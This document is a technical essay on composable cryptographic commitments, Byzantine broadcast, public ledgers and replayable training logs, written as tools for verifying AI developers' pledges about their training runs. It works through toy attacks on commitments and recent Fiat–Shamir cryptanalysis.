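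A real party with a faster connection than its rival expected could do the same. More elaborate protocols need only a limit on how long messages take to arrive and on how far the parties' clocks drift apart. These limits have to hold only while the parties generate the string, so two laboratories with synchronised clocks could generate it once and rely on it later.

Relativistic protocols use the speed of light to enforce the deadline. Light takes a millisecond to travel 300 kilometres, so a party that far away whose string is due sooner must choose it before the other string can arrive. This requires each side to be sure where the other's equipment is. Quantum communication alone gives the simulator no comparable advantage, and Broadbent and Karvonen's version of the theorem covers several quantum models.

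### An ideal hash function

A random oracle is an idealised hash function that answers every new query with fresh random bits and every repeated query with the same answer as before. In practice, designers use a standard function such as SHA-256 in its place. Nobody has to run a ceremony or keep a registry.

A random oracle lets a simulator both extract m from the salted hash C = H(m, r) and equivocate, neither of which it could do in the plain model. A committer has to query the oracle on (m, r) to compute C. The simulator answers these queries, so it can find the one that produced C and read off m. To equivocate, it publishes a random C, waits until it learns m, picks a salt r and sets the oracle's answer for (m, r) to C. The salt is random and long, so almost certainly nobody has queried that pair before.

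With a real hash function, no one can get a list of the queries or set the answers. The proof therefore covers attacks that use the function as a black box, but not attacks that exploit its code.

### When everyone shares the same setup

The original UC framework gives each protocol run its own private setup. If the setup is a reference string, the participants must obtain a new one for every run, and no other protocol may use it. In practice, though, the whole internet shares one string or one hash function.

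*Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* (Canetti, Dodis and colleagues, 2007) extended the definition to cover setup that every protocol shares, and proved that a shared reference string does not make composable commitment possible between two parties. The simulator must use the same string as everyone else and can no longer choose it, so it loses the trapdoor, and the original impossibility proof still holds. The result applies to any setup that only publishes information, including a random oracle that does nothing but answer everyone's queries.

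One practical consequence of the loss is that proofs can stop being deniable. Suppose a developer gives an inspector a zero-knowledge proof of some confidential fact, using a reference string used only in that conversation. The inspector can't use the transcript to convince a third party, because anyone could have created a string with a trapdoor and forged the conversation. If the proof uses a string that everyone trusts, no forger has the trapdoor, so the transcript is evidence that the developer took part. Sharing a string can also weaken binding commitments. One version of Canetti and Fischlin's protocol becomes malleable as soon as two runs use the same string.

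Canetti and colleagues offer two repairs, both of which require an authority to do slightly more than publish information. The first is a registry in which each party registers a single key for life and uses it in every protocol. The second is an augmented reference string. The authority publishes a short string and keeps a master secret, from which it can derive a personal key for any named party. It gives each key only to the party named, and honest parties never need to collect theirs.

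The commitment protocol for augmented strings uses the personal keys in two ways:

1. To open a commitment, the committer proves that either the value it reveals is the sealed one or it knows the receiver's personal key, without showing which. A real committer does not have an honest receiver's key. When the receiver is corrupt, the simulator can collect the receiver's key and use it to equivocate.
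2. Before sealing anything, the parties toss coins for an encryption key. The receiver seals a random string, the committer replies with another, and the receiver opens the first so that they can combine the two. When the committer is corrupt, the simulator can use the committer's personal key to change the first string, and so steer the result to an encryption key it can decrypt. The committer then seals its bit and also sends an encryption of the opening data if the bit is 0, or random noise if it is 1. By decrypting this, the simulator extracts the bit.

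The authority must be honest until the commit phase ends. Earlier commitments stay secure even if the authority later becomes corrupt or someone steals the master secret. The simpler protocol with registered keys lacks this protection, because anyone who gets a committer's secret key can read that committer's old commitments. Hofheinz and colleagues proposed a third repair and suggested implementing it with tamper-proof signing devices such as smart cards.

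Composable commitments from a shared hash function took longer to achieve. *Practical UC security with a Global Random Oracle* (Canetti, Jain and Scafuro, 2014) obtained them from a single oracle that all protocols share, with no other trusted setup. The oracle also shows the simulator relevant queries that other protocols have made, which restores extraction. A later version adds equivocation by letting the simulator set the oracle's answers. Honest parties can check whether someone has set an answer, so they can detect a real attacker who does this, but the simulator can hide its own changes from the attacker.

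Whether an ordinary salted hash is composable depends on which of these oracles is used. Chiesa and Fenzi (2024), in *zkSNARKs in the ROM with Unconditional UC-Security*, note that it is composable if the simulator can set the oracle's answers, but not if the simulator can only observe queries. *GUC-Secure Commitments via Random Oracles* (2022) shows more generally that if the simulator can only observe queries, no protocol with one message to seal a value and one to open it can be secure.

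### Trusted and transparent proofs

The same choices arise for zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that consist of a single message. Some need a trusted setup, meaning a string with a trapdoor that someone must destroy, because anyone who holds the trapdoor can prove false statements. Others have a transparent setup, which involves no secret and needs only public randomness or an agreed hash function. Their security depends entirely on the hash function and any other hard problem the proof relies on.

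Until recently, the usual way to make either kind composable was to encrypt the secret information behind the proof and attach the ciphertext, so that a simulator with the decryption key could recover the secret. This makes the proof at least as long as the secret, so a developer who wanted to prove something about a terabyte of private data would have to send at least a terabyte.

Chiesa and Fenzi showed that Micali's original construction and BCS, two well-known transparent designs, need no such addition. Many proof systems in use are based on BCS. In both designs, the prover writes out a long proof, publishes its Merkle root, and opens only the few entries that the hash function selects, so the published proof stays short. The prover has to submit every entry to the oracle to build the tree, so the simulator can recover the long proof, and the secret with it, from the list of queries.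 Their theorem holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power, as long as they make a limited number of queries.

Bobolz, Farshim and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar result for Groth16, an existing proof system with a trusted setup, establishing its composable security without significant overhead. They idealise the algebraic group behind the proof instead of the hash function, and let the simulator observe certain computations in that group. *Universally Composable SNARKs with Transparent Setup without Programmable Random Oracle* keeps the setup transparent without letting the simulator set the random oracle's answers.

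### Where the idealised hash can mislead

In many interactive proofs, the verifier sends random challenges, each after the prover has fixed its previous answers. The Fiat–Shamir transformation replaces each challenge with a hash of the conversation so far, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone. Chiesa and Fenzi's two constructions use this transformation to reduce the proof to a single message. If the hash function is modeled as a random oracle, the prover cannot predict a challenge before fixing everything the challenge depends on. But a real hash function is a short program that a prover can write into the statement it is proving.

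Cryptographers had long known of artificial proof systems that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found the same failure in a natural class of systems already in use, as Fenzi (2026) recounts in *How to prove more false statements*. Their attack can prove false claims about the output of a program that the attacker wrote. The program computes the hash itself to predict the challenge, then adjusts its behaviour so that the false claim passes. Replacing SHA-256 with another hash function would not help, because the attacker could write the new one into the program.

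Fenzi extended the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement, including variants of two other designs, Spartan and Aurora. Making the first challenge depend on the generated statement instead of the program fixes this. Fenzi proves that the proof is then as sound as the underlying protocol is for statements that no program generated.

Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the 2025 result as exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks, because the statements involved are still highly contrived. This is less reassuring for claims about a training run than for cases where the verifier chooses the program, because the developer usually writes the training code and could contrive it on purpose. Programming errors are a more immediate danger. In one real verifier, the last challenge did not depend on all of the prover's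 data, so a prover could forge a proof of a false statement. Auditors found the flaw and the developers fixed it.

Some researchers are trying to remove the need for an ideal hash function. *Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs* (Ganesh and Weiss, 2026) applies Fiat–Shamir to a broad class of proofs without assuming a random oracle. Its construction uses commitments to the prover's messages that are both extractable and equivocal, the two properties a UC simulator needs. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) aims for a version that stays secure when attackers can study the hash function's code.

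### Weaker security without setup

Two parties who have no setup they both trust can still get part of the guarantee through super-polynomial simulation, a relaxation that gives the simulator more computing power than any feasible attacker. With a security parameter of n = 1,024, for example, the simulator might take n^(log₂ n) = 2^100 steps. This relaxation mainly puts at risk other protocols that rely on hard problems. Canetti, Lin and Pass, in *From Unprovability to Environmentally Friendly Protocols* (2013), note that such a protocol is sure to stay secure only if it could withstand an attacker with the simulator's computing power.

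A second drawback of relaxed security is that designers can't rely on it to build a large protocol from separately proven parts. If a large protocol uses an ideal auction and a designer replaces it with a real one that is secure in the relaxed sense, the large protocol might no longer be secure, even in that sense.

Angel-based security restores this ability to build protocols from parts. It gives both the attacker and the simulator access to an imaginary helper, or angel, that has great computing power but answers only certain queries. *Adaptive Hardness and Composable Security in the Plain Model from Standard Assumptions*, by Canetti, Lin and Pass, uses an angel that opens only commitments made by corrupt parties. The simulator can therefore extract the value a corrupt party committed to. A cheating receiver cannot do the same to an honest committer by running the simulator, because the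 angel does not open honest parties' commitments.

This works only if opening other commitments doesn't help an attacker read an honest one. Canetti, Lin and Pass built a commitment scheme with that property from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The existence of such functions is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. The drawback is a longer exchange, since the number of messages increases with the security parameter.

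The angel exists only in the proof, but other protocols must remain secure when an attacker can consult it. With the first angel, Canetti, Lin and Pass could guarantee this only for protocols that finish in a fixed number of rounds. Ordinary secure web connections don't meet that condition, because a server may run any number of them at once. Their 2013 paper uses a different angel that is safe for any protocol with a standard type of security proof, which shows that an attack on the protocol would yield an attack on some simple hard problem. The main internet security protocols have proofs of this type, including TLS, which protects web traffic.

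## Why is broadcast impossible too, and what does a public record assume?

A commitment has one receiver, but a developer usually makes its pledges to several verifiers, who need to know that they all heard the same thing. Suppose a developer tells verifier A that every training run will stay below 5 × 10^25 operations, and tells verifier B that the cap is 7 × 10^25. If it then trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, it has broken its pledge to A, but B sees no violation.

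Broadcast is the task of sending one message to many receivers so that they cannot end up with different versions. *Toward an Algebraic Theory of Systems* (Matt, Maurer and colleagues, 2016) defines it by two conditions. Consistency means that all honest receivers output the same message, even if the sender is dishonest. Validity means that if the sender is honest, the honest receivers output the message it sent. A dishonest sender can still broadcast a false message, as long as all honest receivers get the same one. The receivers may also agree that the sender is at fault.

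Three parties cannot build broadcast from private channels between each pair if one party may be dishonest. Unlike the theorem about commitments, this result holds even when no other protocol is running.

### Three parties and one liar

A and B can compare what the developer told them. A reports 5, and B reports 7. As far as A can tell, either the developer told them different things, or it told them both 5 and B is lying. In the second case A must output 5, because validity requires honest parties to output the value an honest developer sent. A cannot tell the two cases apart, so it outputs 5 in both. By the same reasoning B outputs 7, so a developer that tells them different things can make them disagree.

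Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that further messages do not help, even if the parties exchange infinitely many. Engineers had generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty one. Pease and colleagues showed that n parties can tolerate m dishonest ones if and only if n is at least 3m + 1, so more than two thirds must be honest. (Lamport, Shostak and Pease later retold the problem as one of generals besieging a city, some of them traitors. Computer scientists therefore describe a party that may lie in any way it likes as Byzantine.)

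A third verifier, C, is enough to protect against one liar. The developer sends each verifier its cap, and each verifier tells the other two what it received. Every verifier then has three reports and adopts any value that appears at least twice. If the developer sends 5, 7 and 5, all three verifiers settle on 5. If it sends 5, 7 and 9, they all record that it gave no valid cap. If the developer sends 5 to everyone and C lies about it, A and B each still have two reports of 5. Protecting against three liars takes ten parties and four rounds of messages.

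### Four programs in a ring

Matt and colleagues give a short proof for the three-party case. Suppose a broadcast protocol exists. Take A's program, B's program and two copies of the developer's program, one with the input 5 and the other with the input 7. Connect them in a ring, with the 5-copy next to A, A next to B, B next to the 7-copy, and the 7-copy next to the 5-copy. All four programs run honestly, but each pair of neighbours could equally be in an ordinary three-party run with one liar:

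- For the 5-copy and A, the rest of the ring could be a dishonest B that is also running a copy of the developer's program. By validity, A outputs 5.
- For the 7-copy and B, the rest could be a dishonest A doing the same. By validity, B outputs 7.
- For A and B, the rest could be a dishonest developer running its own program twice. By consistency, A and B output the same value.

These three outcomes cannot all happen in one run, so at least one of the three guarantees must fail at least a third of the time. That is too often even for a protocol that allows occasional errors. The proof does not depend on how the programs work internally, so it would also apply to parties that communicate by analogue signals.

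Broadbent and Karvonen use a similar arrangement but start from a more general question. Instead of assuming a broadcast protocol and deriving a contradiction, they ask what must be true of any three-party resource r that can be built from pairwise channels. They treat the four connected programs as the result of three different attacks, one by each party. As in their two-party proof, security lets them replace each attack with the ideal resource and a simulator. All three descriptions refer to the same four programs, so

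r with s_A = r with s_D = r with s_B

where s_A, s_D and s_B are simulators for a dishonest A, developer and B. Broadcast enters only at the end, when they check it against these equations. With s_A attached, an honest developer broadcasts 7, so B receives 7. With s_B attached, A receives 5. With s_D attached, A and B receive the same value, which is a contradiction.

The equations could rule out other three-party tasks in the same way, whereas the direct proof covers only broadcast. Satisfying them is necessary for a task to be possible, but may not be enough. Broadbent and Karvonen's argument doesn't need the bent wires of their two-party theorem. It also lets each pair start with any shared state, so giving every pair its own secret key doesn't make broadcast possible.

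### What signatures change

Digital signatures make broadcast possible. In the ring, a dishonest B had to run a second copy of the developer's program, which it cannot do if the program uses a signing key that only the developer has. To claim that the developer said 7, B must now produce a 7 signed by the developer. If the developer signed both figures, A and B can exchange the signatures and prove to anyone that the developer contradicted itself.

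Simply forwarding signed messages leaves a loophole, which Decentralized Thoughts (2019) illustrates with a two-round protocol. The developer sends nothing in the first round, then sends a signed 7 to B alone in the second. B outputs 7, but the protocol ends before B can tell A.

In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong (1982) closed the loophole by requiring one more signature each round. A party accepts a value in round k only if k different parties have signed it, starting with the sender. It then adds its own signature and passes the value on. In the example, B ignores the late 7 because it has only one of the two required signatures.

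If at most t parties are dishonest, the protocol runs for t + 1 rounds. A value accepted in the last round has t + 1 signatures, so at least one of them belongs to an honest party, which has already sent the value to everyone else. At the end, each party outputs the value it accepted if there is exactly one, and otherwise concludes that the sender is at fault. Each party needs to relay at most two values, since two are enough to expose the sender. The protocol works however many parties are dishonest. Dolev and Strong also proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in t rounds or fewer when at least two parties are honest, even if the dishonest ones only fail to pass messages on.

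The signatures are useful only if A and B have the same public key for the developer, because a developer that can give them different keys can split them as before. Rambaud's *Adaptively Secure Consensus with Linear Complexity and Constant Round under Honest Majority* therefore describes a key registry as a way for each party to broadcast once before the protocol begins. Signatures then let the parties use that one broadcast to make many later ones. A few dozen developers and governments could meet this requirement easily by printing their keys in the text of an agreement. A plain bulletin board of keys is enough for broadcast, though not for composable commitments.

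### When announcements run in parallel

A developer with one signing key may have many announcements in progress at once. Suppose it honestly announces a cap of 5 for this year and, in a separate run of the protocol, a cap of 7 for next year. A dishonest B can copy the signed 7 from the second run into the first, add its own signature and send it to A. This gives A two different caps for this year, both validly signed, and A wrongly concludes that the developer is at fault. Chen, Dong and colleagues describe this in *Composable Byzantine Agreements with Reorder Attacks* as borrowing signed messages from one run for use in another.

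Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin (2004), in *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement*, proved that the problem affects every signed agreement protocol, not only Dolev and Strong's. A protocol can stay secure when just two copies run in parallel only if more than two thirds of the parties are honest, the same bound as without signatures. Running the copies one after another is safer, but protocols that make no random choices still have a limit. If such a protocol takes r rounds and tolerates a third or more dishonest parties, it can stay secure for at most 2r − 1 runs, which is seven for a four-round protocol.

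The remedy is to give every run of the protocol a unique identifier that all the parties know, and to include it in everything they sign. B then cannot pass off a signature on "cap for 2028: 7" as a statement about 2027. Lindell and colleagues showed that, with such identifiers, the parties can run any feasible number of copies at once, however many parties are dishonest. Signed training records need identifiers too, so each signature should cover the developer's name, the training run and the entry's position in the log.

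Identifiers don't protect against every kind of break-in. *A New Look at Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Generals* (Gupta, Gopal and colleagues, 2012) considers malware that takes over one run on a verifier's computer and steals the keys used in the other runs. The computer still follows the protocol in those other runs, so the paper requires it to reach the same result as the honest parties. Under this requirement, no protocol works for even two parallel runs if more than half of the parties may be compromised. Seven verifiers could withstand three compromised computers but not four.

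### What a public record assumes

Several proposals for verifying training runs rely on a public ledger. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer posts its plan before the run and a Merkle root of its checkpoints after each pass through the data. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer posts Merkle roots of its training states before the checkers choose which intervals to examine, so that it can't alter those states afterwards. Either scheme would be much weaker if the developer could show different roots to different checkers, because each checker might then be examining a different history of the run.

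A ledger must also work for people who read it later, and Dolev and Strong's protocol fails them if half or more of the parties are dishonest. The protocol accepts or rejects a message based on when it arrived, and Decentralized Thoughts points out that a server cannot prove the arrival time to someone who was offline. An inspector who arrives two years later and gets conflicting answers from two equal groups of servers cannot tell which group is honest.

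There are several ways to run such a ledger, and they ask readers to trust different things.

| Ledger | What readers assume | What can happen if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Government registry | The operator shows everyone the same entries and doesn't rewrite them | Readers may never notice |
| Transparency log with cross-checking | Readers can compare what they received | Different versions stay hidden while readers cannot communicate |
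| Blockchain | Enough of the participants, or of the computing work, is honest | Attackers can rewrite entries or create conflicting histories |

A government registry is the simplest public record to build and may be enough for a domestic regulator, but a rival state has little reason to trust it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) has users stream their training runs to one publicly trusted website, which need not be run by a government but requires similar trust in whoever runs it.

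A transparency log makes the operator easier to check. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Its logs use Merkle trees, so an operator can prove efficiently that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. This stops an operator from deleting an entry unnoticed, but not from keeping two versions of the log and showing them to different people. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, concludes that readers therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

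Cross-checking reduces that trust. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposes three ways for users, websites and auditors to exchange what they have received from a log. Two signed roots that cannot belong to the same log prove that the operator cheated. But cross-checking detects a split only after it has happened, and it fails if the operator can keep the two audiences apart, as a government that controls its country's internet connections might. A few verifiers who meet in person could compare roots by reading 64 characters aloud.

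Blockchains spread the job over many participants. In some designs, readers assume that honest participants do more computing work than attackers. That assumption might not hold when the party under scrutiny owns some of the world's largest computing clusters, although a long-established chain that runs on specialised hardware would be hard to overpower.

Other designs use a fixed committee of servers. Suppose two rival blocs run three servers each, and outside readers think either bloc might cheat. If messages always arrive by a known deadline, one honest neutral server gives the honest side a four-to-three majority. If delays are unpredictable, Rambaud shows that agreement is impossible unless fewer than a third of the servers are dishonest, whatever setup the parties share. The blocs would then need four neutral servers, for a total of ten.

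If the relevant assumption holds, a ledger entry proves that a particular string existed by a particular date and that everyone saw the same one, but not that the string was new. To show that a record is no older than a certain day, a developer has to include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices.

The entry also doesn't show that the record behind the hash is true or complete. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which links its training records in a chain of hashes, states that its ledger does not try to prove that each training step was correct. A developer could post hashes of two different logs for the same run and later open whichever one suited it. To prevent this, the ledger's rules must allow only one entry for each identifier, and someone has to check that the developer hasn't registered the same run twice under different names.

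## Does the theorem limit sealed claims about training runs?

Under the impossibility theorem, two rival AI developers who trust no common setup cannot build a composable commitment. This might suggest that neither can seal anything the other should rely on, and that cryptography has little to offer pledges about training.

The conclusion is too strong. Under the theorem, the rivals cannot have one very demanding guarantee, that a commitment will behave like an ideal envelope whatever other protocols run beside it, but many sealed claims about training runs need less than that. Canetti and Fischlin had contract signing, electronic commerce and zero-knowledge proofs in mind, so any lesson for AI pledges is an inference from their theorem.

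### Two labs seal their caps

Suppose labs A and B agree to announce their compute caps for next year. Neither wants to go first, because the other could then adjust its cap, so they agree to seal their figures on Monday and open them on Friday. They use Pedersen's scheme with the earlier toy numbers (p = 23, g = 4 and h = 9) and measure compute in units of 10^25 operations. Lab A seals 5 with r = 3 and posts 8. Lab B mauls A's commitment as the rival bidder did, by multiplying it by g, and posts 9.

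On Friday, once A has opened its commitment, B opens the 9 as 6. B's cap is 10^25 operations above A's, although B knew nothing about A's figure on Monday. If B had squared the 8 instead, it would have posted 18 and could have opened it as 10, twice A's cap. Either way, B gains the advantage of moving second. (In this tiny group, 9 also happens to equal h, so B could open its commitment as 0 with r = 1. Such a coincidence would almost never happen in a large group.)

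Requiring the last lab to seal to open first would stop B, which would have to name its figure before A reveals anything. B couldn't name a related figure, because working one out from the 8 alone would mean learning something about A's figure, which hiding prevents.

The rule fails if A has already opened its commitment to someone else. For example, if A shows its opening to its own regulator on Wednesday and the regulator's copy leaks, B can open first on Friday.

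### Remedies that need no trusted setup

The labs could put a name and a session number inside a hash:

C = H(name, session, r, m)

If B copies A's string, the opening will show A's name. The order of the items matters with SHA-256 because anyone who knows a message's hash and length can compute the hash of that message followed by fixed padding and any ending they choose, without knowing the message itself. Under the simpler formula H(r, m), B could therefore seal A's entire confidential log with a page of its own added at the end. Putting the name first and giving every item a fixed length prevents this.

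A hash function can be collision resistant and still let someone turn a hash under A's name into a related one under B's. Designers who rely on this remedy assume the function behaves enough like a random oracle to prevent that.

Another remedy is to make each lab prove that it knows what it sealed. For Pedersen commitments, a short proof works as follows, with all the exponents taken mod 11:

1. Lab A picks two random numbers, a = 2 and b = 4, and sends T = g^a h^b, which is 4.
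2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, e = 3.
3. Lab A sends u = a + em = 6 and v = b + er = 2.
4. The verifier checks that g^u h^v equals T × C^e. Here both sides are 1.

The random a and b mask A's secrets. Anyone could calculate m and r from a prover's answers to two different challenges for the same T, so a prover that can answer reliably must know m and r.

However, B can cheat if the two labs prove their knowledge to each other at the same time. B presents A's T = 4 as its own. When A sends the challenge 3, B sends it back to A and receives the answers 6 and 2. B adds the challenge to the 6 and answers 9 and 2. This passes the check for B's commitment, since 4^9 × 9^2 and 4 × 9^3 are both 18 mod 23. B has used A's answers to convince A that it knows its own sealed figure.

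A could finish its proof before B's begins, so that B would have nobody to answer a fresh challenge for it. This works as long as A isn't giving the same proof to somebody else. Or each lab could compute its challenge by hashing T with its commitment and name, so that A's answers wouldn't fit B's challenge. This would again rely on the idealised hash function.

Under the standard definition of non-malleable commitments, as Canetti and Fischlin summarise it, the sealing itself prevents a party that receives an unopened commitment to x from committing to any value that depends on x, except x itself. If each sealed message includes the committer's name, a copy of x is useless to anyone else.

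Dolev, Dwork and Naor showed how to build such commitments without setup, assuming only that one-way functions exist. In their design, the committer's name determines the order of a series of small proofs. A and B have different names, so at some point B faces a challenge it cannot pass on to A.

These commitments do not contradict the theorem because their security proof can rewind the cheating party, whereas a UC simulator cannot rewind the environment. Their guarantee is also weaker. They protect A's figure only from a rival using the same scheme, so an agreement between the labs should require both to use the same one. An even weaker version lets B seal a related value but not open it. That would be enough here, since only the opened caps count.

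### When a seal does need composable security

The plain-model remedies suit a single exchange with fixed rules, but a verification regime could be much more complicated. A developer might seal one record for six regulators, each running its own software and talking to other developers. B's use of A's answers was easy to spot because only two protocols were running. With many verifiers, nobody can list in advance every conversation that might help someone cheat.

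The verifiers can provide the missing trust by running the helper servers themselves. With six regulators, this works as long as a dishonest developer and the regulators who would collude with it don't make up a majority.

Reusing a sealed record inside later proofs is harder. A developer might seal its log in January and prove in June, without opening it, that the logged total is below 10^26 operations. If the proof relies on a public string, the developer may have seen that string before writing the log. Canetti and colleagues warn that even some composable zero-knowledge proofs might not stop a malicious prover from proving a false statement chosen after seeing the string. Designers can choose a proof system that prevents this failure, but for a guarantee that covers every protocol using the same setup, they need registered keys, an augmented reference string or a suitable shared random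 oracle.

Canetti and colleagues suggest that a kind of post office could run either of the first two. The secretariat of an international agreement could do this, but rival states would have to trust it not to cheat while developers were sealing their records.

Composable security is also useful when an inspector opens only part of a log. If the inspector chooses 100 entries out of a million, the other 999,900 should remain secret. Composable commitments guarantee this, and so do separately salted hashes if SHA-256 behaves like a random oracle whose answers the simulator can set. But no commitment can hide what the opened entries reveal about the others, so an inspector who sees checkpoints 40 and 42 will know a good deal about checkpoint 41.

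The choice of setup has a large effect on efficiency. Both of Canetti and Fischlin's protocols seal one bit at a time, so a 256-bit Merkle root takes 256 commitments, while a salted hash can seal it in one step. With either protocol, a developer that sealed one root a day during a 116-day run would need almost 30,000 commitments. The first protocol also needs a reference string that grows with the number of commitments, while the second uses one short string.

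### A perfect commitment to a false log

Suppose the theorem were false and every developer could use F_com, the ideal envelope. A developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations but logs 0.9 × 10^26 and seals that figure. When the developer opens the commitment, F_com gives the regulator the false figure of 0.9 × 10^26, even though the commitment was perfectly hiding and binding.

Binding stops the developer from changing the sealed string, but it doesn't ensure that the string is true. F_com accepts any value the committer supplies, and its definition includes nothing about chips or electricity. A proof of knowledge doesn't help, because the developer does know which figure it sealed. The developer could even give a valid zero-knowledge proof that the sealed figure is below 10^26 when the true figure is higher. A setup assumption that avoids the theorem's limit wouldn't make the log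 any more accurate.

Sealing does stop the developer from revising its account later. Suppose a regulator obtains electricity records for March. A developer with an unsealed log could rewrite its March entries to match. If it had sealed the log in April, it couldn't, and the regulator could check the entries against records the developer might not have expected anyone to see. Sealing helps expose a false log only if there is independent evidence to check it against, such as the results of rerunning part of the training.

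The theorem and the problem of verification do have a similar structure. In the impossibility proof, the simulator fails because it has no advantage over a real participant. Similarly, a verifier who receives only the developer's own messages cannot tell whether the developer kept its cap if a developer that broke it could send the same messages. A trapdoor gives the simulator an ability that real participants lack, and a power meter or an informant might give the verifier evidence that the developer cannot fake.

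This is only an analogy, and the impossibility of composable commitments does not imply that verification is impossible. The simulator exists only in a proof, and its trapdoor is safe only if nobody has it in reality, whereas a power meter is useful because a real inspector can read it. In the impossibility proof, the cheat can run the simulator's program as easily as the simulator can, but a false training log, even if possible to produce, may cost too much to be worthwhile, especially if it has to include a consistent series of checkpoints.

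### How long a commitment lasts

Binding has to last until the developer opens the commitment, and hiding has to last as long as the contents are sensitive. SMBlog notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, and raises the concern that adversaries could record messages now and decrypt them decades later. Training methods probably lose their commercial value much sooner, but a log that a developer seals now and opens in a dispute five years later still has to withstand five years of new attacks, some of which AI will discover.

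One example is the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December 2026. The companies say the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are designed to resist quantum computers. NIST (2026) had already expressed confidence in those standards, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST seemed to be referring to separate research that Anthropic had published, not to the undisclosed findings.

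Unofficial reports point to elliptic curves. According to Soghoian, the security researcher Bruce Schneier said a source had told him of a break in P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the weakness affects elliptic-curve cryptography and that Anthropic had known of it since at least October.

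None of these accounts mentions a weakness in hash functions. The NSA's advisory doesn't settle whether one exists, because the list Valsorda quotes from it covers only key exchange, signatures and certificates. The companies' assurance about NIST's standards is somewhat better evidence, since one of those standards, SLH-DSA, makes signatures entirely from hash functions. But SLH-DSA's designers meant it to stay secure even if someone found collisions, whereas a hash commitment relies on collisions being too hard to find.

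There is also a general reason to expect hash functions to last. Cook's *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that public-key methods have a lot of mathematical structure that a new discovery could exploit, while SHA-256 has comparatively little. AI has nevertheless made some progress against designs with little such structure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, though the attack affects no system in use.

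Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Green, who thinks the current move to new algorithms is an ideal time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, unless AI undermines all the hard problems or "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". Minicrypt is a hypothetical world with one-way functions but no public-key encryption. Ordinary commitments, digital signatures and Dolev, Dwork and Naor's non-malleable commitments would still be possible there.

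A later break does not affect all old commitments in the same way.

| Commitment | New ability | What the developer could do to an old commitment | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hash | Creating collisions | Nothing, unless it prepared two openings before sealing | Nothing |
| Pedersen | Computing discrete logarithms | Open it to any figure | Nothing |
| Canetti and Fischlin's protocol | Decrypting without the key | Nothing | The sealed bits |

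SHA-1, an older hash function, illustrates the first case. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published a collision in 2017, 22 years after the function became a standard. Their attack creates two files that have the same hash. It cannot find a match for a file hashed earlier, so it would not help a developer change a commitment made in 1998.

In the last row's protocol, each commitment includes an encrypted copy of its opening, which the simulator needs for extraction. Anyone who breaks the encryption in ten years can read what the developer sealed today. Canetti and Fischlin note that composable commitments need not be unconditionally hiding or unconditionally binding, and that one of their protocols is neither.

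A break in elliptic curves could also undo some trusted setups. Valsorda points out that the NSA's list includes pairing-based cryptography, most of which uses groups with about 2^256 members. Groth16 proofs rely on pairing-based cryptography. If an attack made it feasible to compute discrete logarithms in those groups, an attacker could calculate the trapdoor from the public string and prove false statements about sealed records, even if every participant in the original ceremony had deleted its secret.

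High cost might not be much protection against the attack. US officials said the findings posed no "immediate and widespread" threat, which Valsorda suggests could mean that few organisations can afford the attack yet. Large AI developers would probably be among those few, and they are the ones whose commitments a regulator would be checking.

A developer can renew an ageing Pedersen commitment by posting a salted hash of its opening, m and r. When the developer opens the commitment, m and r must match both the commitment and the hash. Renewal works only if the developer did not already have the attack when it posted the hash, because otherwise it could have hashed a false opening. Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exact discovery dates, so an outside verifier could not tell which of their older curve-based commitments were safe to renew. Posting the hash with the original commitment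 would avoid this problem, because the developer would have to break both schemes to change its figure. However, the figure would no longer be unconditionally hidden.

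## Can a developer prove what a training run did without trusted chips?

A sealed log becomes evidence about a training run once a verifier can check its entries against the calculations they describe. This is possible because training is a series of steps that anyone with the same inputs can repeat. In each step, the chips run a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), work out how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors (the backward pass), and adjust the weights to reduce those errors. If a developer claims that a batch turned checkpoint 41 into checkpoint 42, a verifier with both checkpoints and the batch can rerun the step from checkpoint 41 and compare the result with checkpoint 42.

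Recomputation, in which a verifier repeats the logged training, can support the claim that a certain dataset, procedure and amount of compute produced a certain model. The verifier doesn't have to trust the chips that did the original work. Recomputation cannot rule out other runs, because the verifier can't repeat a run that the developer left out of the log.

### Logs that a verifier can replay

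*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) turns recomputation into a protocol for proving that someone trained a model, intended for ownership disputes and outsourced training. The developer records the weights at intervals, the data points used to get from each recorded state to the next, signatures of those data points, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in one step.

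The verifier then repeats some of the steps. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the test that every recorded step should pass:

d(θ′, g(θ, x)) ≤ ε

Here θ and θ′ are the recorded weights before and after the step, x is the data, g is the training rule, and d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε is necessary because two honest runs of the same step rarely produce exactly the same weights.

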